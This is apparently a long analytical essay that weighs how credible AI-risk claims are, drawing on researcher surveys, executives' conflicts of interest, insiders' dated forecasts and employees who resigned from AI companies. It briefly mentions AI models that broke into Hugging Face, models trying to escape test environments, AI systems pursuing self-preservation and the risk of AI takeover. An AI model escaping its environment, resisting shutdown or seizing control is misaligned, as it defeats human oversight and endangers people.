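Jensen Huang has reasons to stay calm about AI risk beyond the chip sales that a slowdown would cost Nvidia. The company also bought Anthropic shares in a private placement alongside the public offering, The Tech Portal reports, and gains if Anthropic grows. Amodei's proposal to restrict chips for China threatens Nvidia more directly. Huang lobbied the Trump administration for months to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and it agreed in December 2025, according to Lau and colleagues. When Huang resigned during a scandal in November 2026, Trump pressed the board to take him back, and it did eleven days later. Huang had agreed with Trump about alarmism before that, so gratitude can't explain his view, but he now has another reason not to contradict the president.

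Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. The delay makes him more credible than Huang on one point, since Meta gave something up and showed that a company can hold back without an agreement, despite competition. But Meta is behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and a slowdown that froze the ranking would hurt it. Meta also put $65 million into the midterm elections to oppose AI regulation, then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a report by Teddy Schleifer that Mowshowitz quotes.

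Yann LeCun's stake goes beyond open models. He argues that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy quoted him in September, and his new company, AMI Labs, is developing a different approach. Investors would have less reason to fund it if they believed that today's models were on the way to superintelligence. But he said the same for years at Meta, which was building language models itself, so Alexander's argument from dates helps LeCun as much as it helps Amodei.

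## How insiders' risk estimates and forecasts compare with outsiders'

LeCun and Amodei both run AI companies but disagree sharply about the danger, so comparing famous executives can't show whether working for such a company changes a person's estimate of the risk. Surveys of many researchers might show this. If money or inside knowledge makes people more alarmed, company staff should give higher estimates than university researchers. A gap alone wouldn't show whether money or knowledge caused it. If there is no gap, neither has much effect, unless something else cancels it out.

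### Three surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Scott Alexander cited its work as evidence that outsiders are worried too. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth round. AI Impacts collected the responses in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so the answers predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the alarm that followed. The project wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

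Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries one open question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 4% for a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that appears to be the same one. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 responses. This was the smallest of the three surveys and the only one that asked about the reasoning behind people's estimates.

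| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Result | Industry and academia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,580 published researchers | 10% | The chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | In the 2023 round, a median of at least 5% in each |
| University College London | 3,718 researchers | Probably 4% | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk | Similar shares |
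| Field | 111 people, two-thirds of them academics | 10% | Whether catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Average 3.13 | Industry 3.57, academia 3.27 |

None of the three surveys found people in industry clearly more alarmed than academics. In Field's survey they were slightly less alarmed, but only about 18 of his respondents worked in industry, and chance would often produce a gap of that size. Researchers who specialise in AI safety differed greatly from both groups, averaging 1.57. Only about ten took part, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. So far, what people work on predicts their alarm much better than who employs them.

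Sceptics of AI risk can argue that people who are already worried choose to work on safety, while Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments for concern. He asked people how well they knew terms such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew that term well or fairly well. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

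This supports Field's theory less than it seems to. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are also more likely to believe in it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. A small experiment Field ran also counts against the theory. He randomly gave people one of four short texts, including a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention the subject. None of the texts changed people's opinions much. A few minutes' reading may not be enough to overcome unfamiliarity, but if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, one would expect some effect.

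The low response rates are a bigger problem for AI Impacts' survey, because people who find talk of extinction silly may not bother to reply. A commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) made this objection to the previous round, which had a 15% response rate. AI Impacts replies that its invitations don't mention risk, that it pays people $50, and that about 95% of those who start the survey finish it. In 2023, researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. That is hard to explain if the estimate was high because people already worried about AI were more likely to respond.

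*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average risk estimate of 50.5% from a self-selected audience at a Harvard event. The average in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 16.2%. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

Researchers who see a sizeable chance of catastrophe can still expect AI to be good for people on the whole. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Researchers also disagree about slowing down. When AI Impacts asked respondents what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace.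 A letter that calls for ways to slow AI, like the one company employees signed in July, therefore represents the views of only part of the field.

### How 10% and 3% can both be true

The two teams asked different questions, and the 3% and the median of 10% don't conflict. Karanam presents the 3% as a "clear corrective" to media hype about extinction, but journalists could as easily use the 10% to argue that the hype is justified.

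Suppose a hundred researchers all believe there is a 10% chance that AI will some day cause human extinction and a 90% chance that it will flood next year's elections with misinformation. If asked what worries them most, they might all say misinformation. Extinction would then score 0% on Karanam's question, even though every one of them puts its probability at 10%.

According to Portfolio, 83% of AI Impacts' respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas, out of 24, that concerned them most for the next five years. Their choices were scattered, and even the most popular area, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a top worry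 but only twentieth by severity, although the severity ratings came only from people who knew the area.

The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. In other categories, 4% of researchers worried about keeping AI aligned and under control, 2% about advanced AI and 1% about people losing power to it. Adding these to the 3% for existential risk gives about 10%, but the true share is somewhat lower because one answer could fall into several categories. Karanam herself notes the larger group who worry about control, though her headline doesn't mention it.

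It is still odd for someone to put the chance of human extinction at one in ten and worry more about fake news. Some people may discount the danger because it seems far off, and others may not hold the 10% firmly. AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable" and vary with the wording. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as the chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that somebody who means 0.0001% would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

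The survey is good evidence that researchers don't dismiss the danger, which is mainly what AI Impacts uses it to show, but poor evidence that the right estimate is 10% rather than 3% or 20%.

AI Impacts' survey of researchers allows a rough comparison with insiders' public estimates. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of its question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% had given at least 10%, depending on the wording, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is therefore higher than most researchers' figure but not unusual, though his phrase may cover more outcomes than the survey did. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a much stronger claim than the survey's median answer, even though the numbers are similar. He meant human extinction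 within ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), whereas AI Impacts' main question has no deadline and counts a permanent loss of power as well as extinction.

### The staff who are missing from the surveys

"Industry" in these surveys means anyone who works on AI for a company, including people at banks, carmakers and small software firms. These people have seen no more of an unreleased frontier model than a professor has, and they own no shares in its maker. AI Impacts thinks frontier staff are probably under-represented in its sample, because their companies publish less and less at the conferences where it finds names. The finding that industry and academia agree therefore doesn't show whether staff at OpenAI and Anthropic agree with outsiders.

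Public statements by insiders can't show what insiders as a whole think. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter has grown to 1,171 signatures, but nobody asked the employees who didn't sign for their views. Palisade Research's interviews have a similar limit, because they were with people who wanted to talk.

The closest thing to a proper comparison is a set of 25 interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed those who agreed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and non-profits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research and, if so, whether this could set off an intelligence explosion.

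Most of the current frontier staff saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. The academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Former frontier staff held mixed views. They all disagreed less about whether automated AI research would be dangerous. Of the 25, 20 counted it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the few who were hardly concerned were mostly academics.

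Both groups described pressure to think as they did. Frontier staff said they discussed these scenarios regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. A PhD student said that an academic who raised them risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic, traces this caution to the "AI winters", when researchers had a bad name for promising too much and the field responded by valuing rigorous results over predictions. University researchers therefore also have something to lose by sounding alarmed, though they risk their reputations rather than a fortune.

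Experience inside a company may also make insiders' forecasts better informed. One former employee told Field and colleagues that people there remember what the models could do two and four years ago, and which objections "just turned out to be false". But participants also said that deep believers tend to leave academia for the frontier companies, which would mean they held their beliefs before they joined. The more sceptical participants added that companies have a reason to exaggerate, because they answer to investors instead of peer reviewers.

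The four former employees could help to separate these explanations, since they have the experience but no longer draw the salary, but four people with mixed views don't settle much. The sample wasn't random either, as ten of the 25 interviewees came through recommendations and the interviewers' own contacts, some of them from a training programme in AI safety. Field did most of the transcript coding alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts. Field and colleagues didn't ask interviewees to estimate the probability of extinction, so we still don't know whether frontier staff as a whole would give a higher figure than the 10% given by AI Impacts' respondents.

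Newer surveys have the same gap. Cybernews, a technology news outlet, questioned 103 researchers who had written AI papers in early October 2026, a month after Coxon's resignation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed researchers favour slowing or stopping, and may be describing the same survey with those two answers combined. The sample is small and the news that month was frightening, but these answers are some evidence that alarm isn't confined to the companies.

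Any frontier company could fill the gap cheaply by letting an outside pollster survey all its technical staff anonymously, using AI Impacts' questions. Any result would be awkward for the company, which may be why nobody has announced such a poll.

### Insiders' forecasts that have come due

Some of the insiders' nearer-term predictions include dates, so people can check them. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. That October he claimed that the 90% prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with.

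Anthropic's later figure seems inconsistent with that claim. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own software in May 2026. It would presumably have said so if the share had been above 90%. In October, Amodei may have been thinking of particular teams or counting differently. Even so, his forecast seems to have been at least eight months too early at Anthropic, where it had the best chance of coming true, and the share across all companies must be lower.

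Amodei was still much closer than most people would have been. Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, according to the company. Someone who had guessed in March 2025 that the share would reach 20% by the following spring would have been more than 60 percentage points too low, while Amodei's "essentially all" was less than 20 points too high. Anthropic is assessing its own work, but Coxon's testimony in New York also supports the claim that AI writes most of the code. Neither the company nor Coxon measured how much of an engineer's job consists of writing code. Engineers also spend time deciding what to build and, where people still do it, checking the result.

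OpenAI's best-known forecast is a target. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and added that it might totally fail. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

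OpenAI set this goal, defined it, measured it and announced the result. The measurements are less impressive than the announcement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Human interns need help too, so OpenAI may have met its goal on a lenient reading. Outsiders could have scored it strictly only if OpenAI had published a definition and a test in advance.

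The announcement also doesn't settle the dispute between frontier staff and academics in the 2025 interviews. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that the hard part of research was having "groundbreaking" ideas, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will be important. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. If OpenAI has succeeded, that supports the frontier staff's view that AI would get good at carrying out research, but it doesn't resolve the student's objection.

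In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, so his forecast remains open until 2030. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a real effect on the group Amodei was worried about, but as the paper's title suggests, it is much smaller than the loss he described. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because he said only that AI "could" do this and gave a wide range of dates.

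These three forecasts are the ones, out of many, that reporters remembered. Reporters would not have covered a cautious prediction by an Anthropic engineer that came true on time, or a boring one that failed.

### The forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP that asks experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) the same questions about AI. The experts include some industry leaders as well as scientists, economists and policy researchers, so the panel isn't made up entirely of outsiders. But most of the experts have no access to unreleased models.

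The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

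On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with a time of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks the record had covered most of the distance that experts had expected to take more than eight months. Their forecast amounted to a doubling about every seven months:

log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.18 doublings, and 8.4 months / 1.18 ≈ 7.1 months.

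The experts would have been right only if the record had barely changed for the rest of the year, and companies have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra. The institute said in another 2026 post, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

This case also illustrates the advantage of inside access. When the survey opened, Mythos already existed and Anthropic's staff knew how capable it was. The panel had only the company's public warning, and anyone who dismissed that as marketing, as Altman did, would have ignored useful evidence.

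The panel expects artificial general intelligence much later than company leaders usually do. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists, and if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. But the institute's definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An executive who says that general AI will arrive in 2028 may be using a less demanding definition.

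Even within one survey, forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 as the year when machines will have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked a question that sounds almost the same, about automating every occupation, they gave 2098, according to Portfolio.

*Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The figure is doubtful, because a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the institute behind LEAP misreported the answers to that question. If the figure is roughly right, most experts think the insiders' fastest scenarios are unlikely but not absurd.

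The direction of the outsiders' revisions is more informative than any single date. AI Impacts' estimate of when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, then 2047, then 2042. Among the 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in 2025 and 2026, both groups raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters by more. Forecasters without a systematic bias should revise upward about as often as downward, but these forecasters keep moving towards what the companies had been telling them. This suggests that outsiders have been too slow to react, though it doesn't prove that the companies are right about the distant future, since excitement can influence a whole field.

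Amodei expected advances in AI coding too soon, while the panel underestimated how quickly AI would manage longer tasks. For AI progress over the next year or two, a listener could reasonably choose an estimate between the insiders' and the panels', probably nearer the insiders'.

### What a good record on capabilities is worth

Being right about capabilities supports only part of a forecast of catastrophe. In the invented four-step example used earlier, the outsider's estimate came to 1.5%. Suppose that the insiders' record on code persuades him to raise the chance that someone builds superintelligence soon from 50% to 80%. If he leaves the other three steps alone, the total becomes

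0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

Even if he became certain that superintelligence was coming and that its builders would not align it any better, his total would be only 6%, a 30% chance of losing control multiplied by a 20% chance that most people would then die. To reach Hubinger's 10%, he would have to raise at least one of those two estimates, and neither Amodei's forecast about code nor OpenAI's intern bears on either.

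A record of predicting how models misbehave would be more relevant, and insiders could build one. For example, they could predict how often a new model will try to get out of its test environment and let outside evaluators count the attempts. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet comes close to such a prediction because it gives a period of 6 to 12 months. But he said only that it could happen, so if it hasn't happened by the end of September 2027, his critics will say he was wrong, and he will be able to reply that the companies' precautions worked.

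## What makes a departing employee credible

Amodei, Altman and Hubinger have all warned the public about AI while working for the companies that build it. Others resigned before speaking out, and listeners often trust them more because they no longer need the company's approval or draw its salary. But those who left differ in what they saw, what they sacrificed and what they have gained since. Few are whistleblowers in the strict sense of people who disclose non-public information about wrongdoing or danger. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls Jacob Coxon a whistleblower, but his resignation post contains no document, test result or incident that wasn't already public.

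### What they had seen

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after a decade there and about half a century of work on neural networks. One of his main arguments in interviews was that digital systems can copy what they learn to one another almost instantly, while people have to teach each other slowly. Making or assessing this argument doesn't require access to unreleased models, so his authority comes more from his career in the field than from his job at Google.

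Coxon is 27, and his authority comes almost entirely from recent work inside the companies. Bode complains that he had been at Anthropic for "all of four months" and that people like him lack the experience or credentials to predict extinction. Bode is right about the four months but leaves out most of Coxon's career. In his resignation post, reprinted by Revkin (2026) in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he did research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in total. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) describes him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models, and as a co-author of research on how neural networks work internally.

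The short stay matters most for his claim that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but race anyway because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. Two people who still work there have confirmed parts of this. His complaint that many people at OpenAI haven't grasped the stakes rests on more than two years of working with them. But he spent nearly all that time making models more capable, and he moved to safety research only a week before he resigned. So he is a better witness to how fast the models were improving, and how colleagues talked about it, than to how well the safeguards worked.

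Mrinank Sharma could have said much more about safeguards, since he led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until he resigned in February 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner both left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, so they have no first-hand knowledge of the models that broke into Hugging Face. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so what he had seen as an employee was five years old when he joined the board of its non-profit in September 2026.

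### What they gave up

Kokotajlo has the best-documented sacrifice. When he left, OpenAI expected departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. He refused, which put nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms.

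William Saunders, who had resigned from an OpenAI safety team a few months earlier, told a Senate committee in September 2024 that anyone who refused to sign the company's exit agreement would lose all their equity, and anyone who signed could not tell people that the agreement existed (quoted in San Francisco Public Press). Before May 2024, the lack of complaints from most people who left OpenAI was therefore no reason for comfort, because the company was paying for silence and had arranged for nobody to find out.

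Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares before any had vested. He told Mills that employees must stay six months before any of their stock vests, and that he left after four. An AFP interview, published as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), says only that he resigned before his shares had "fully vested", which could mean he kept some. His own account is more specific and more likely to be right. His first shares would have vested in about the second week of November, shortly before Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in the largest public offering ever. He couldn't have known the exact listing date, but the company had filed confidentially for the offering in June.

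Nobody has published the size of his grant. The average of $44 million per Anthropic employee is a poor guide because it includes founders and people who joined when the shares were worth a tiny fraction of their present price. He still gave up the prospect of a great deal of money. The Free Press Journal reports that the cost barely affected his decision. That may reflect how frightened he was, but it may also reflect the OpenAI shares he already owned, whose value he hasn't disclosed.

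At a Stanford event in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given up his shares if AI might kill everyone. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said, "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He added that he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. A few days later, after people had mocked him online, he promised to give the full value of his shares to AI safety organisations, but didn't name any.

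The promise is worth something, but less than it would have been in September, when it would have shown what he was willing to do without being pressed. By November he also had a reputation to repair. But a man trying to manipulate an audience would probably have prepared a better answer for Reich.

Hinton gave up relatively little by leaving Google. He was 75 and had sold his start-up to the company a decade earlier. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. This claim was modest enough to be believable without a large sacrifice.

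Aschenbrenner's departure isn't evidence of his convictions, because OpenAI dismissed him, accusing him of leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that his real offence was a memo to the board about the company's weak security. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't settle either case without the internal records, since OpenAI has a reason to discredit former employees, who may themselves want to describe an ordinary dismissal as punishment.

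### What a high price proves

Kokotajlo's refusal was a costly signal. An example with invented numbers shows how much a listener can learn from such a signal. Suppose 100 people leave an AI company in a year, and all would call it dangerous if doing so were free. Twenty are firmly convinced and would give up as much as $3 million to say it. Thirty are moderately worried and would give up $500,000. The other 50 want attention, or revenge on a manager, and would give up $100,000.

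| What speaking costs | People who speak | Share of speakers who are firmly convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20% |
| $300,000 | 50 | 40% |
| $2 million | 20 | 100% |

If speaking costs $2 million, only people who value it more than that will speak, and in this example they are all sincere. A listener who hears a warning therefore doesn't need to worry that the speaker has hidden motives.

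He still doesn't know whether the warning is correct. Suppose a researcher at the company has a 25% chance of becoming firmly convinced if the danger is real, and a 15% chance if it isn't, because some people arrive already believing in it and their colleagues reinforce the belief. A listener who thought the danger 10% likely would then move to

(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 0.025 / 0.16, or about 16%.

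If the researcher gave up $2.9 million instead, the listener would be no more convinced, because the smaller sum would already have deterred anyone insincere. People have sacrificed much more for beliefs that turned out to be false. The listener learns more if the researcher's conviction depends closely on the facts, and the size of the sacrifice doesn't show whether it does.

Even as evidence of conviction, the amount a departing employee gives up needs some adjusting. The relevant figure is the loss the employee expected when making the decision. If Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would relent, his expected loss was about $1 million. That was probably still painful, and nobody outside knows what odds he had in mind. A given loss also matters less to someone who is already rich, and any reward for speaking, such as a job, a book or a following, reduces it.

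The table also shows the drawback of an expensive signal, since at $2 million, 80 of the 100 leavers say nothing. One of the 30 moderately worried people may have seen the most important log but keep quiet because she isn't worried enough to give up her savings. A law that protects her will also encourage people with grudges to speak, so the average warning will be less convincing. This leaves a listener who can judge only by sincerity worse off, but an investigator who can ask for the log still benefits.

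### Claims that someone can check

The departing employees also differ in how much they left for others to check. The last column is a judgement of what an investigator or reader could do with each claim.

| Leaver | Left | Main warning | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Google, 2023 | AI may destroy humanity | No, though they can assess the argument |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | The company punishes critics and can't be trusted with very powerful AI | The first part, from the contracts |
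| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, 2024 (dismissed) | OpenAI guards its secrets poorly | Only with access to the company |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | No |
| Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users | Partly |
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Both companies are gambling with people's lives | Partly |
| Christiano | OpenAI, 2021 | People may lose control of AI permanently | No |

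Kokotajlo made the most successful claim of the seven. It was about a contract, so once journalists had the documents, nobody had to take his word for it. OpenAI's retreat also confirmed that the terms existed. This doesn't make his forecasts about superintelligence more accurate, but it does show that OpenAI had used money to stop people from speaking, which is a reason to discount its reassurances from the same period.

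Sharma's letter gave the vaguest warning of any departing employee's, which is frustrating because he probably knew the most of them about how Anthropic protects its models from misuse. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Readers can't tell whether he meant a suppressed safety finding or ordinary office compromises.

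Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned the same week in a New York Times essay, citing deep reservations about the company's plans for advertising. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising built on this material could manipulate them. The plan was public, and regulators could examine how the advertisements work. Her prediction that the company would drift towards maximising engagement can also be tested over time. Her warning depends less on inside knowledge than the others, except Hinton's, and is much easier to act on.

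Coxon's post makes a forecast, that AI systems will be able to "hack anything", and a judgement, that neither company is acting responsibly. His most informative claim is a report of what people say in private. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in conversation. This contradicts the theory that executives exaggerate the danger to promote their products. However, he didn't name or quote these people, so nobody can check his account with them.

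When Mills asked him about misconduct, he was more careful than in his post and said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors. He worried that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes went too far inside the company and helped people justify continuing. His admission that he had seen no compromise weakens the charge in his post, but it makes him more believable, since someone inventing a scandal wouldn't volunteer it.

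In November he told AFP that Anthropic planned to begin recursive self-improvement as early as 2027, and that this could lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of that year. Both statements have dates, but the first will be easier to check. Anthropic could still dispute what counts as self-improvement.

Forlini (2026) objects that Coxon's warning, which drew more than 150 million views within two days, doesn't say what anyone should do about it. In his post, Coxon did support agreements between American companies to slow down, raise the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, and urge researchers to call for different conditions. None of this is much use to an ordinary reader, which may be Forlini's point. But a warning can be correct without including a plan, so the objection is about its usefulness rather than its accuracy.

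### Who backed them up

Employees had resigned with dire warnings before, mostly from OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that this time current employees of the company publicly agreed. They included Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. Marks, who said he was writing in a personal capacity, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

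The remark about seniority adds to what Coxon said and fits his account of private fears. If it is true, the alarm doesn't come mainly from inexperienced staff, contrary to Bode's description of them as spooked young men. Senior people have also seen more, but they own more shares and have spent longer among like-minded colleagues, so their concern could have other causes.

Marks and Hubinger are weaker as independent witnesses because they posted in response to Coxon, within a day or so, and work at a company that selects for concern about safety. When three people from one company say that their colleagues fear extinction, it is reasonable to accept that the colleagues do, but the three statements are little more evidence than one that the fear is justified.

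Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at the rival company OpenAI, went further still, putting the risk at 70% without strong regulation or a coordinated slowdown, the Free Press Journal reports. His estimate is slightly at odds with Coxon's description of "many" OpenAI staff as not having absorbed the stakes, though Williams is only one person.

Christiano returned to OpenAI by joining the board of its non-profit, and so far this hasn't silenced him, though critics might expect it to make him more guarded. In November, two months after joining, he spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #194*. He was responding to a public METR report on how much AI is accelerating AI research. Kokotajlo, who has no such inside access, responded to the same report by making an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario. Christiano's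 warning therefore doesn't show that he learned anything alarming on the board.

### The people who don't resign in public

An engineer who thinks her company is handling the risks well stays, or takes another job and thanks her colleagues, without writing a farewell post about the risks. Public resignations therefore come almost entirely from unhappy people, however well the company is handling the risks.

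Suppose that one in a thousand of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 workers would resign in alarm each year even if the company were perfectly safe. It would then lose about five such people a year, with a more than 99% chance of losing at least one. The public would therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that someone had left in alarm. It would learn more from a sharp rise in the number, but nobody publishes a count of who left and why. Without that count, critics also can't show that leavers like Coxon are rare exceptions.

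Some disenchanted employees leave for other reasons. According to *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026), Andrew Ho quit OpenAI after eight months because he had concluded that the AI companies were tremendously overvalued. He still has $700,000 in OpenAI equity, which he says is worth less than its official price. He would profit if other people disagreed with him, so a listener should believe that he means it. His claim about the share price doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, but it shows that people with similar access can come away unimpressed as well as frightened.

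Money also affects who leaves and when. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, have resigned over safety after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. People may wait until they can afford to leave, so the public hears from them later than it should. Coxon, unusually, left two months before he would have received his first shares.

He isn't certain that he was right to leave. At Stanford he said he hadn't convinced himself that he was having more impact outside than he would have had by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out returning to a lab. He doubts his tactics but hasn't withdrawn anything he said about the danger. His doubt suggests that two people with the same fears could make different choices about whether to leave.

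### What leavers gain afterwards

A person who gives up one interest often acquires another, and Aschenbrenner is the clearest example. Two months after OpenAI dismissed him, he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI as capable as a human researcher was plausible by 2027. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which bets on the growth of AI. He now stands to gain if his forecast proves right, and also if investors believe it. Investing on the basis of his own forecast is arguably to his credit, though most of a fund's money belongs to its clients. His warnings about espionage should be judged separately, because weak security at AI companies isn't obviously good for his investments.

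The reputation and funding of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project depend on people taking superintelligence seriously, so it would suffer if AI progressed less than expected over the decade. But he has also published detailed, dated forecasts, and being wrong would hurt his reputation more than it would hurt that of an executive who says that something "could" happen.

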